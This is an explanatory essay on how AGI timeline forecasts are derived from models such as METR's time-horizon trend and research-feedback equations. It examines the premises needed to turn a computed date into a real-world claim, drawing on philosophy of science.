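# From forecasting model to real-world claim: the premises behind model-based AGI timelines

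## Why a computed date is not yet a forecast about the world

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people do, and an AGI timeline is an estimate of when it will arrive. Some timelines are educated guesses, while others come from forecasting models, in which a researcher writes equations for how AI progresses, fills in the numbers and calculates a date. As early as 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec compared the speed of computers with that of the brain and arrived at a date of 2010. By 1999 he had revised his estimate to 2040.

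A forecasting model has variables, quantities that change, such as the amount of computation used to train an AI system. Equations relate the variables to one another and to time. The equations contain parameters, such as the number of months a quantity takes to double, which somebody has to estimate or guess. Once the parameters have values, the rest is calculation, and the output is usually the date on which some variable crosses a threshold that the modeller has labelled AGI or a step on the way to it.

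Nobody knows the parameters exactly, so many modellers use Monte Carlo sampling. They assign probabilities to a range of values for each uncertain parameter. A computer then draws one value for each at random, calculates the date, and repeats this thousands of times. The resulting dates have a spread and a median (the date that half the runs fall before). The spread reflects only the modeller's doubt about the parameters, because every run uses the same equations and the same threshold unless the modeller has made those vary too.

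With or without sampling, a model's result is conditional on its equations and the numbers put into them. The calculation alone does not show that AGI will arrive around the computed date. That claim also needs bridging premises, which are assumptions outside the model's derivation that must hold before its result bears on the world. For example, Eli Lifland, who helped to build the AI Futures Model described below, ran it with his own parameter values and got a median of late 2030. He then gave mid-2032 as his actual view, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for data shortages that it left out.

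### The main kinds of timeline model

In her 2020 report on "biological anchors", Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a system comparable to a human brain and projected when a developer would have that much. She counted better algorithms as extra computation. The combined quantity, training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, is usually called effective compute. Her median date was 2050.

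Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) and GATE, a model from the research organisation Epoch AI, keep the brain-based estimate of what AGI requires and add a feedback loop. Both divide AI research and development into many tasks. As effective compute grows, AI automates more of these tasks, and the added research effort raises effective compute further. Davidson's original settings gave a date of 2040. Computation and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected, and with newer data the same equations give the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE's median settings give 2034.

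Time-horizon extrapolation starts from test results rather than from the brain. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimates each system's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. When the horizons of successive leading systems are plotted on a logarithmic scale against their release dates, they lie close to a straight line. The forecaster extends the line until it reaches a task length that seems to amount to AGI.

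The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project published in December 2025, combines the horizon trend with a feedback loop in three stages. The first extends METR's trend to an automated coder, an AI that can replace an AI company's whole coding staff. This stage allows for slower growth in computation, for AI speeding up research, and for a bend in the trend. The second stage tracks "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, until AI matches the best human researcher. The third covers how fast AI improves once human researchers have nothing to add, up to superintelligence. Only some of the parameters rest on data. The project's members guessed the others, and they invite anyone who disagrees to enter different values on their website.

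### A date worked out by hand

Extrapolating a time horizon is simple enough to do on paper, which makes it a good specimen. Suppose the horizon is h today and doubles every D days. After t days it is h × 2^(t/D). Set that equal to a threshold H, take logarithms to base 2, and the date falls out:

date = start + D × log₂(H / h)

The logarithm is just the number of doublings between the present horizon and the threshold.

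The calculation starts from Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026 and to which METR gives a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. The threshold is 167 hours, a month of full-time work (2,000 hours a year divided by twelve). A forecaster might choose this threshold because they think a system that can carry out month-long projects would count as AGI, but the number has no special status, and another forecaster might well choose a different one. Going from just under 12 hours to 167 is a 13.9-fold increase, or 3.8 doublings.

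The doubling time depends on how much historical data one fits. METR gave three doubling times when it released version 1.1 of its task suite in January 2026, and counting forward from the beginning of February 2026 gives a different date for each.

| Systems in the trend | Doubling time | Time to 167 hours | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 338 days | January 2027 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 498 days | June 2027 |
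| Since 2019 | 196 days | 745 days | February 2028 |

So the choice of where to start the trend line accounts for a thirteen-month difference between the dates. Raising the threshold from one working month to one working year requires 3.6 more doublings and gives dates from November 2027 to January 2030. The starting horizon is also uncertain. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 falls to 7 hours 11 minutes when it excludes publicly available tasks, which moves the dates two to five months later.

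The doubling times in the table do not include a correction that is already in the 11 hours 59 minutes figure. On 3 March 2026 METR fixed a mistake in its curve-fitting, and the fix lowered the horizons of recent systems by up to 20% and those of earlier systems by less. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, and horizons have doubled roughly eight times since the start of 2024, so the corrected doubling times are probably a few per cent longer and the dates a few weeks later.

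METR revised its chart on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Relaying a report in The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent systems, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks of about a work week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. If a work week means 40 hours and the count begins in September 2026, when OpenAI released Astra, the formula gives April 2027, which is inside the older range. Since the new figures are rounded and secondhand, reported through two news outlets, the three dates in the table are better to reason with.

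Monte Carlo sampling would turn the three dates into a distribution, but its range would depend on the ranges chosen for the inputs. If the doubling time varies between 89 and 196 days, and the starting horizon varies over the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6, which Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts at 5.3 to 66 hours, then the earliest possible date is the end of May 2026, which has passed, and the latest is October 2028. Many informed people think the 2030s likely, and the sampling is no evidence against that view, because the equation cannot produce such a date from these ranges.

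### What has to be added

The arithmetic above is valid, so anyone who accepts the equation and the inputs has to accept the date. But the formula contains only a starting day, a doubling time and two task lengths. None of these terms refers to AGI, and the same formula would work for any other quantity that doubles at a constant rate.

People do treat model results as forecasts about the world, often without explaining the step. A post on the forum LessWrong, *metr time horizons now 10x year*, cites METR's faster doubling since 2024 and calls the rate "suggestive of short (median 3-year) timelines to AGI". The post also predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, but the quoted sentence leaves the reader to work out how a growth rate on a set of software tasks relates to the arrival of AGI.

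Written out in full for the middle row of the table, the argument looks like this.

1. Result in the model: starting from 11 hours 59 minutes and doubling every 131 days, the horizon reaches 167 hours in June 2027.
2. Correspondence premise: the model's variables and milestones stand for identifiable things in the world, so that a 167-hour horizon on METR's tasks marks the arrival of AGI.
3. Measurement premise: the data and estimates measure the quantities that the variables stand for, so that 11 hours 59 minutes and 131 days are close to the true horizon and its true doubling time.
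4. Form premise: the real quantities are related as the equation has it over the whole range used, so that the horizon goes on doubling at a constant rate from 12 hours to 167.
5. Completeness premise: nothing left out of the model would change the answer much, so that no new cause speeds up or slows down the trend before June 2027.
6. Conclusion: AGI arrives around June 2027.

The division into four is this report's own. The literature has no agreed list, and someone else might reasonably merge two of the premises or split one. But the conclusion loses its support if any of the four fails, and there is already evidence that each might.

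Correspondence matters most in this example. METR draws its tasks mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and it picks self-contained tasks that a program can score. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs. The revised November chart came with some tasks that call for judgment. In one, AI systems had to design new evaluations for METR's own researchers, and the staff found none of the designs useful, as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of its own two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. A system with a work-week horizon should do far better than that on such short tasks if task hours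 were equivalent in both settings, and evidently they are not. AI could therefore reach a 167-hour horizon on schedule, and a great deal of ordinary research, let alone other work, could still be beyond it.

The first measurement problem is the lack of data on long tasks. Of the 31 tasks in the January suite that should take a person eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and used estimates for the rest. *How to game the METR plot*, an earlier critique, pointed out that the original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range in which the leading systems of 2025 were advancing, and concluded that nobody should draw large inferences about AGI timelines from so few. The January suite is bigger, but the interval of 5.3 to 66 hours suggests that it still has too few tasks at the longer lengths the leading systems have now reached.

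The growth rate of the time horizons seems more robust than their level. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on LessWrong, carried the uncertainty about human completion times through to the results. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the slope of the trend line, but it does change the number of doublings still to go. Here the change is 1.2 doublings, or between three and a half and eight months at the doubling times in the table. ErnestScribbler cautions that the doubling time itself could be off if METR's stronger testers tended to get the harder tasks, and the data to check this are not public.

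The January suite could not reliably test the form of the equation over most of the line from 12 hours to 167. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite, which had no task longer than 30 hours. The stretch from 16 hours to 167 makes up 3.4 of the 3.8 doublings. Within the range that METR did cover, multiplying the time horizon by the same factor has not been equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without METR's assumption that difficulty for AI rises in step with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. However, the November suite has much longer tasks, and according to Faisal the exponential trend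 has not broken there. This supports the premise, as far as the new tasks reach.

It is easy to misjudge whether a forecasting model is complete, because a trend line already reflects many causes that nobody wrote into it. Spending, chips and research staff all grew during the years that METR fitted, and the line needs no separate term for them as long as they keep growing in the same way. The forecast can go wrong when a cause changes, as AI's own contribution to AI research may be doing. METR examined internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its systems at nearly twice its earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae, in *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. METR called the estimate very uncertain, and Anthropic removed most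 of the key evidence from the published version. But if an effect of that size exists and grows, a model with a constant doubling time will predict too late a date. A shortage of chips or money would push the date later.

None of this shows that June 2027 is wrong. AGI might arrive then for reasons unrelated to METR's tasks, or errors in two premises might cancel out. Rejecting a premise removes a reason to believe the date, but it doesn't support a different date.

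A more modest conclusion also needs fewer premises. In January 2026 Cotra used the same arithmetic to forecast METR's own measurements. The horizon was then about five hours and had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which pointed to somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. She raised that to 24 hours in case the trend had sped up, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. Her forecast relied on the doubling time holding for about two doublings, but not on the measured horizon amounting to AGI. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 came out at roughly 12 hours, and by March Cotra thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative. The work week that Faisal reports for November is about 40 hours, the top of her range, though on a different set of tasks.

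## What philosophers of science say is needed to learn from a simplified model

Anyone who models a complicated system makes assumptions they know to be false. The time-horizon formula, for instance, has AI progress running at one fixed rate and leaves out companies, budgets and chip factories. Philosophers of science have long argued about how people can learn something true from such a model. Most of their examples come from economics and climate science, but the same problem applies to an AGI date calculated from a model.

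### From an imaginary market to a real one

In *Credible Worlds* (2000), the economist Robert Sugden approached the question through two well-known models. One is George Akerlof's 1970 model of the market for "lemons", or bad used cars. One group of traders owns all the cars, and a second group values each car at one and a half times what it is worth to its owner, so every car should change hands. But only the owner knows how good a car is. At a price p, the only owners willing to sell are those whose cars are worth less than p to them. Because quality is spread evenly from zero upwards, the cars on offer are worth p/2 on average to their owners and 3/2 × p/2 = 3p/4 to the buyers. Whatever p is, buyers won't pay it for cars worth only 3p/4 to them on average, so no cars sell. If neither side can tell good cars from bad, trade goes ahead.

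The proof is sound, but no real market has just two types of trader, or buyers who value every car at exactly 50% more than its owner does. Akerlof has shown how a gap in knowledge affects trade when everything else is as he assumed. He wants readers to believe something about markets where everything else is different, and Sugden points out that this can't be deduced from the model. Akerlof could have made only a claim that does follow, by listing every assumption of the model as a condition, but Sugden says this would be a theorem with almost no empirical content.

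Sugden thinks people cross the gap by induction, which is reasoning from particular cases to more general ones. If certain causes produce a result in the model, and those causes also operate in the real world, there is reason to expect the result there too. Someone who has seen racial segregation in Baltimore, Philadelphia and Detroit will expect to find it in Cleveland, because the cities are alike, and Sugden thinks an imaginary city can serve as one more case. His second example, the economist Thomas Schelling's checkerboard, is such a city. Two kinds of coin sit on a grid of 64 squares, some of them empty, and a coin moves if, say, fewer than a third of its neighbours are of its own kind. Sharply separated neighbourhoods form, even though under this rule every coin could stay in a mixed one.

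Sugden thinks that the more credible such a model is as a description of a place that could exist, the better it supports a conclusion about Detroit. He compares the model to a realistic novel. The model's assumptions have to be consistent with each other and with what we know about how people behave, but they needn't describe any particular place.

In *Progress in Economics*, the philosophers Anna Alexandrova and Robert Northcott object that people judge credibility by what they already know, so credibility can't take them beyond that knowledge. They accept credibility as a way of choosing which hypotheses to consider, but not as a reason to rely on one. In Sugden's defence, familiar assumptions can have unfamiliar consequences, and Schelling's readers did learn something they hadn't expected. But this doesn't justify the inductive step, and Sugden admits that nobody has really succeeded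 in justifying induction. He later argues in *Credible worlds, capacities and mechanisms* that his account captures significant aspects of what scientists actually do.

A forecaster who wanted to defend the horizon formula in Sugden's way would have trouble with the first step, because the formula describes the horizon doubling but includes nothing that causes it to double. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and the AI Futures Model are easier to assess because both describe a feedback loop, which a reader can find credible or not. But a credible model supports a claim about a tendency better than it supports a specific number. Taken literally, Akerlof's model implies that no used cars sell at all, but he used it to explain why they sell cheaply. Someone who used a feedback model the same way could conclude that AI research will tend to accelerate, but would still need other grounds for a date.

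### When the simplifications produce the result

Some simplifications do little harm. A physicist who ignores air resistance can study gravity by itself and account for the air later. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright holds that a good model isolates a cause in this way and shows its capacity, meaning what it contributes whether or not other causes interfere. Negative charges, for example, push each other apart even when something else holds them in place. To apply the model, one adds back what it left out. Alexandrova and Northcott explain that Cartwright thinks much of this correction has to come from outside the theory. The builders of a laser, for example, need to know how particular materials react to one another.

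Cartwright doubts that many economic models isolate anything. In "The Vanity of Rigour in Economics" (1999), she argues that economics has few well-established principles and that a modeller can't derive much from those alone. To get a definite result, the modeller adds assumptions about who the agents are and what they can do. These assumptions are there to make the derivation work, not to remove a disturbance as ignoring the air does. If the conclusion depends on them, it may hold only in the model, however rigorous the proof.

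One way to test a model's result is to replace a false assumption with a more realistic one and see whether the result still holds, which philosophers call de-idealisation. In the horizon formula, the obvious assumption to replace is the constant doubling time. With a constant doubling time of 131 days, the formula gives June 2027 as the date when the horizon reaches 167 hours. If each doubling takes 10% longer than the one before, the date becomes late August, and if each takes 10% less time, it becomes early April. The horizon reaches 167 hours in all three versions, but on different dates. The 10% change is also no better founded than the constant doubling time. And trying variants tests a result only against other models, as Sugden observes, so somebody still has to connect those models with the world.

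The main difficulty for Cartwright's account is that causes may not make stable contributions. Alexandrova and Northcott take their evidence from the auctions in which the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) began selling radio frequency licences in 1994. Governments had good reason to fear a badly designed auction. In New Zealand, a student had won a small-town television licence with a $5 bid and paid nothing because nobody else bid. The FCC's advisers had plenty of auction theory, but the models assumed perfectly rational bidders with unlimited budgets, and hardly any dealt with more than one item. The FCC had hundreds of licences to sell, and no one could solve a model with realistic assumptions.

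The economist Charles Plott therefore ran trial auctions in a laboratory. He found that the effect of a rule depended on which other rules were in force and on practical details. For example, a price bubble might start just because bidders in the same room could hear the click of a key when somebody dropped out. A designer therefore couldn't work out the effect of each rule separately and add them up. A defender of Cartwright can reply that she claims stability only within a certain range of circumstances, and Alexandrova and Northcott agree that a modeller with evidence of a stable capacity may rely on it. But they say that in economics, whether the capacity is stable is usually what is in question.

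A forecaster who extends the horizon trend for AI assumes that more computation and better algorithms will keep adding as much to the horizon as they did before, whatever else changes. Cartwright would want evidence for that assumption before trusting the extrapolation.

### Leaving the conditions blank

Alexandrova's own proposal, in *Making Models Count* (2008), is to read an idealised model that is meant to describe causes as an open formula, a sentence with a blank in it: in situation x, feature F causes behaviour B. The model specifies F and B, and the user fills in x. The model's assumptions describe one situation in which the sentence is true, but the user can choose another. Until x is filled in, the sentence is not a claim about the world. Alexandrova and Northcott apply this proposal to the auctions.

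Applying a model then takes three stages. The user chooses a cause and an effect, states the conditions under which the cause should produce the effect, and confirms the resulting hypothesis by finding or building a setting in which it holds. Some of the conditions may come from the model and others from experience. In the auction case, the third stage took most of the work. Students at the California Institute of Technology bid against each other on the FCC's software. The researchers then paid the same students to look for ways to wreck the auction, and ran a separate program to check the FCC's calculations. This produced one package of rules and software that worked roughly as intended. A significant change to the setting would have required testing again.

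Alexandrova and Northcott acknowledge that an open formula gives the user no result to carry over to the real case, so the user has to establish every new hypothesis from scratch. On Cartwright's account, by contrast, a user who has corrected properly for the omitted factors is entitled to carry the model's result over. Alexandrova and Northcott reply that the model still gave the designers categories to start from, and that the drawback is unavoidable because the other methods of transfer are so often unavailable.

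Testing is even harder for timelines, since nobody can build a test version of 2027, but forecasters can do some of it. The sentence "when an AI system has a 167-hour horizon, it can carry out month-long projects" doesn't state the conditions under which it holds, such as how clearly someone has specified the project and who checks the results. Forecasters can use existing systems to test the same claim for shorter horizons and projects. OpenAI in effect ran such a test on its own research tasks, and its agents' modest success rate suggests that the conditions matter a good deal.

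### Reading a model through a key

The cars in Akerlof's model resemble real cars, but other models look nothing like what they represent. The philosophers Roman Frigg and James Nguyen have built an account of how users translate facts about such models into claims about the world. One of their examples is a hydraulic machine that the economist Bill Phillips built in 1949, in which water flowing between tanks represents money flowing through an economy. The user applies a key that converts litres of water into sums of money, much as the scale on a map converts centimetres into kilometres.

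On their account, using a model to represent something involves four things. The model stands for a particular target. It displays features that the user attends to, such as the level in a tank. A key converts these features into others, which may be quite different. Finally, the user attributes the converted features to the target, and only this step produces a claim about the world that can be true or false.

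Frigg and Nguyen can accept the objection that their account makes representation so easy that, with a suitable key, a teapot could represent the economy. Their account explains which claims about a target people use a model to make, and those claims can be false. A general theory of representation can't settle whether a particular key gives true results, so people in each field have to investigate that. A key therefore achieves little on its own, and the modeller still has to defend it.

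Their account is useful in practice because it requires the modeller to write down the key. The horizon formula has more than one possible key. Cotra read the line as a forecast of METR's future measurements, so 24 hours in the calculation meant 24 hours on METR's chart. Someone who reads 167 hours as the arrival of AGI does the same arithmetic with a far more ambitious key. Evidence for Cotra's key lends little support to the other, even though both forecasters could draw the same graph.

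### Judging a model for a job

If the same model can support one claim but not another, it makes little sense to ask whether the model is right. Wendy Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, argues that scientists can confirm that a model is adequate for a stated purpose, but should not try to confirm the model itself, since they usually know from the start that some of its assumptions are false. Calling a model confirmed also encourages people to trust all its results because some of them fitted the data.

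Parker distinguishes two kinds of adequacy. A model is adequate in a single instance if using it that once achieves the purpose, even by luck. It is adequate in a type of use if using it in that way would very likely achieve the purpose. Her example is a model that forecasters use to predict whether a hurricane will push the sea above a dangerous level within 48 hours. To be adequate in this second sense, the model must suit its users, their method and their circumstances, as well as resemble the coast. A simplification that magnifies errors in the starting data can ruin the forecasts under one method of collecting data but not under another. Climate scientists already judge models by purpose, according to *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022). When some of the latest climate models gave unusually high estimates of warming, scientists gave those models less weight, or none, in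 estimating future warming, but still used them for some other variables.

The philosopher Joel Katzav worries that often nobody can tell whether a model meets this standard. Writing about long-range climate prediction, he proposes judging climate models by whether their results are "real possibilities", roughly meaning things we have no good reason to rule out. Parker replies that revealing real possibilities is itself a purpose, and an easier one, so her view can accommodate his proposal. If we still can't tell whether a model is adequate for that easier purpose, she regards this as an unfortunate limit on what we know rather than a fault in the standard.

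Parker and Alisa Bokulich extended the standard to processed data. Jacqueline Mae Wallis (2026) argues, with an example from research on microbes, that the standard can stop being a good tool when the people who generate data are not the people who use them. METR's horizons are in this position, since METR produces them to track what AI systems can do and outsiders then use them to estimate AGI dates.

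Parker would first require anyone using the horizon formula to state their purpose. If it is to predict METR's next few measurements, each new AI system provides a direct test. If it is to show that AGI in 2027 is a real possibility, the standard is lower, and a forecaster would mainly have to address reasons for thinking it impossible. If it is to date AGI to within a year or so, the only direct test is to wait until the forecast is no longer useful. A good record of predicting METR's measurements would then be indirect evidence, and Parker warns that it can be hard to tell how much success in one use supports another.

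### Two ways out of model-land

In *Escape from model-land* (2019), the physicists Erica Thompson and Leonard Smith start from the same idea and ask what a forecaster should do about it. They call the imaginary place where people test models against other models and treat simulation frequencies as real-world probabilities "model-land", and they describe two ways of leaving it.

One way to learn from a simplified model is to test it repeatedly on outcomes that its makers didn't use in building it. This works for what Thompson and Smith call weather-like tasks. A weather centre that issues a forecast every six hours for five years can compare about 7,300 forecasts with what happened, and learn how far ahead and in which conditions to trust them. For climate-like tasks, there may be only one forecast, or the outcome may come long after the model has gone out of use. Thompson and Smith say these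 tasks require expert judgement about how the model relates to reality, including a plain statement of what the model can't represent. In later slides, also called *Escape from Model Land*, Thompson (2024) says that confidence in a forecast comes from the data when the forecast stays within their range (interpolation), and from judging whether the assumptions will continue to hold when it goes beyond that range (extrapolation).

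The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has quantified such a judgement. Its climate models gave a range for the global temperature in 2100 that contained 90% of their results, but its experts judged that the real temperature had only about a two-in-three chance of falling inside that range. In effect, they raised the chance of an outcome outside the range from one in ten to about one in three. Running more simulations would not have shown that this adjustment was needed. Thompson and Smith add that a forecaster who makes no such adjustment is also judging the model's structure, by assuming it is perfect.

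The weak point is the experts, because those who know a model best have often helped to build it, as the climate panel's authors had, and no one has a record of being right on a question like AGI. Even the first way out depends on judgement, as a reviewer of the paper, Arthur Petersen, pointed out, because somebody has to decide whether the tests were good enough. Thompson and Smith accept this and note that structured procedures exist for drawing out and formalising expert judgements. These procedures don't guarantee that the experts know anything useful. But if taking a model at face value is also a judgement, leaving the experts out doesn't avoid the problem, and an explicit judgement is at least open to criticism.

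METR's measurements come closest to weather forecasting, though they cover only a handful of new systems a year rather than thousands of forecasts. Forecasting the date of AGI is a climate-like task, because AGI will arrive once if at all. Lifland took the second way out, using his own judgment, when he gave a later date than his model run produced. Someone who treated the sampled range for the horizon formula as a range for AGI's arrival date would also be making a judgment, that the trend is certain to hold and that METR's tasks are the right ones.

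These philosophers disagree about what can connect a model to the world. Sugden relies on a resemblance that nobody can fully justify, Alexandrova accepts only a fresh test of each hypothesis, and Thompson and Smith think an expert's judgement may have to suffice. None of them thinks the derivation supplies the connection, so more careful mathematics or more simulated runs can't supply it either. They also give much more attention to the correspondence, form and completeness premises than to measurement. Akerlof didn't need to measure anything because he chose his figure of 50%, whereas a timeline modeller has to estimate a doubling time from data and defend the estimate.

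## What the variables and milestones stand for

The correspondence premise requires that the quantity that grows in a forecasting model's equations be the one that matters for AGI, and that the milestone at the end be the event people want to date. The first requirement needs the most care in models with a feedback loop. The standard version of these models has a variable, usually written A, that looks like a measure of how good AI is but measures something more limited. The easiest way to see this is to build the equation up from its parts.

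### The research-feedback model

Many of these models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress in general:

A' = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology and A' is the speed at which it rises. L is the amount of research labour, and δ (delta) is a constant for how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. If it is 0.8, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2^0.8 = 1.74 times as fast, rather than twice as fast. The exponent β (beta) allows for ideas becoming harder to find. Its effect shows up in the growth rate, which comes from dividing both sides by A:

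A'/A = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, the growth rate falls by 29% every time technology doubles. Steady growth therefore requires ever more researchers. Jones suggested that technology itself had provided them by allowing the population to grow.

In the AI version, AI systems do the research, so the size of the workforce depends on chips and software. Suppose a company has enough chips to run 1,000 AI researchers. If it finds a way to halve the computation each one needs, the same chips will run 2,000. Research labour is then the computation available for research, C, multiplied by the efficiency with which AI uses it, A:

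L = C × A

Putting this into Jones's equation gives

A' = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1−β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If the company's stock of chips is fixed, only A changes on the right-hand side. Dividing by A again gives a growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). When λ is larger than β, each doubling of A raises the growth rate, because the extra researchers more than make up for the harder problems. With λ at 0.8 and β at 0.5, the growth rate rises by 23% per doubling, and each doubling takes 81% as long as the one before. If the values are swapped, each doubling takes 23% longer than the one before. Taken literally, the accelerating case implies that A reaches infinity by a definite date, although probably no one in the field expects this.

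Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a simple arithmetic example. Each AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double efficiency. A single researcher takes two months to write them, after which the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months, so progress slows despite the larger workforce. If it takes only three papers, they need a month and a half, so progress speeds up. The pace stays constant if the next doubling takes four papers, twice as many as the first.

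The letter r stands for two different numbers in these models. In Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), r is the whole exponent, 1+λ−β. Forethought uses r for the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles, which is λ/β in Jones's notation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls this ratio the return to research. Both numbers are above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, so either one can be used to tell whether progress speeds up. But the same value of r implies a different change in doubling time under each definition. An exponent of 0.7 makes each doubling take 23% longer than the last, whereas a ratio of 0.7 makes it take 35% longer in Forethought's example.

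### More researchers or cleverer ones

In L = C × A, A must be the efficiency of running AI systems, since L depends on how many researchers the chips can support. Raising A adds researchers without making them cleverer. After ten doublings, the company has 1,024 times as many. Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, concludes that the model describes an explosion of labour rather than of intelligence.

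The version of the model that Ord discusses, by Davidson and three co-authors, starts with AI that can already do research and development as well as a human. Many people would call such a system AGI, or something close to it. The equation can describe what happens after that system arrives, but a forecaster needs something else, such as the horizon trend in the AI Futures Model, to estimate when it will arrive.

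Efficiency is still worth modeling because people can measure it. Ord also thinks the result is useful as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could work on making AI more intelligent as well as cheaper to run, and the fastest route would presumably combine the two. He adds that this leaves an important gap, because the intelligence explosion itself still needs a model.

Efficiency can refer to training a system or to running it. Cunningham and colleagues define efficiency, A, by the computation needed to train a system to a given level of ability. Their simple example is the time needed to train a system that predicts text as well as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which mostly produced rambling text. Better algorithms cut that time by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Because this figure covers only training a system at GPT-2's level, a reader can't infer from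 it how many AI researchers a company could run today, or what the newest systems can do.

Forethought faces the same mismatch. Its evidence on image recognition concerns training efficiency, while its toy model is about the efficiency of running trained models, and it acknowledges that the evidence therefore doesn't translate directly into a condition for runaway growth. For language models, it assumes that both kinds of efficiency double about every six months. That may well be roughly right, but it is another correspondence premise, and the equation would work equally well if it were false.

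Training efficiency is linked to ability. A company that learns to train systems more cheaply can train the same system for less or get a better one for the same money. Forethought gives GPT-3.5 Turbo as an example of a cheaper version of an existing system and GPT-4 as an example of a better one. It argues that new abilities have done much more than lower costs to make AI useful. To include new abilities in its equation, Forethought counts an improvement in ability as one doubling of software if the improvement raises AI's total cognitive output as much as doubling efficiency would.

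That definition needs an exchange rate between better researchers and more researchers. Cunningham and colleagues derive one from earlier work on how much running a system for longer can make up for less training. They estimate that one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many AI tests, is equivalent to having about 16% to 35% more AI researchers. They caution that the estimate is out of date and combines two studies that used different tasks and generations of AI. It's also unclear whether a single rate could cover all research, since a thousand competent assistants can run many experiments but may never think of the one a better scientist would have tried first.

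Ord sees two obstacles to putting intelligence itself into the equation. People disagree about what intelligence is, and even if they agreed on how to rank AI systems, a ranking doesn't determine how far apart the systems are. He illustrates the second obstacle with chess ratings. A program that gains 100 Elo points a year improves linearly on the Elo scale. But that scale is logarithmic, so the program's odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by a factor of about 1.8 each year. Both descriptions are correct, so the claim that a system's ability is growing exponentially has no definite meaning until someone chooses a scale.

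Changing the scale of a measure doesn't always change the conclusion. If a quantity rises without limit, so does its logarithm. But the conclusion can change when one measure has a maximum and the other doesn't. As a machine becomes more reliable, its average time between failures can rise without limit, while the share of tasks it gets right can only approach 100%. Ord thinks METR's time horizon is somewhat like the time between failures. An AI system with an infinite horizon could do the kinds of task in METR's suite with perfect reliability, however long they were. It might still be bad at learning from a few examples or at having original ideas, if the tasks don't test for these abilities.

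### Getting better at AI research alone

AI systems may become more capable as well as cheaper. Cunningham and colleagues consider what happens if the systems improve mainly at the work that feeds the loop. They split capability into two variables: narrow capability, which helps to find better algorithms, and broad capability, which raises economic output. Better algorithms improve both, but only narrow capability leads to further algorithmic improvements.

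Algorithmic progress accelerates if a sum of elasticities is above 1. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another goes up by 1%. The sum has two parts, neither of which includes broad capability. The first is the direct effect of existing efficiency on further progress, which is 1−β in Jones's equation. The second is the effect through narrow capability, which is how much efficiency raises narrow capability multiplied by how much narrow capability speeds up progress. If the direct effect is 0.5 and the effect through narrow capability is 0.8, the sum is 1.3, the same exponent as in the accelerating case above.

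For broad capability to accelerate as well, a further term, which Cunningham and colleagues call a superelasticity, must be high enough. It measures whether a given percentage gain in efficiency adds more or less to broad capability as algorithms improve. When the sum is 1.3, the growth rate of efficiency rises by 23% with each doubling. Suppose a 1% gain in efficiency also adds 10% less to broad capability after each doubling. Broad capability still accelerates, because 1.23 × 0.9 is about 1.11. If the gain adds 30% less, the product is 0.86, and growth in broad capability slows even though algorithmic progress is still accelerating. The two effects cancel when the gain adds about 19% less per doubling.

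Such a loss could result from how AI systems are trained. AI companies have made much of their recent progress by letting systems attempt tasks many times and rewarding the attempts that a program can confirm as correct. This method suits improving algorithms, because a program can time the new version against the old one, but it is much less suited to running a school. Ord argues that with current methods, even unlimited computation might not produce good performance on tasks where nobody has a clear way to rate the results. Cunningham and colleagues point to a lack of data outside the narrow field as another possible cause.

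But their best guess is that the further term is close to zero. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen almost linearly with the logarithm of training computation over many orders of magnitude, so the benefit from a given percentage gain seems not to have shrunk. This is evidence against a general slowdown, but it is weaker evidence about broad capability, because the index consists of test scores and test designers also favour tasks whose answers are easy to check.

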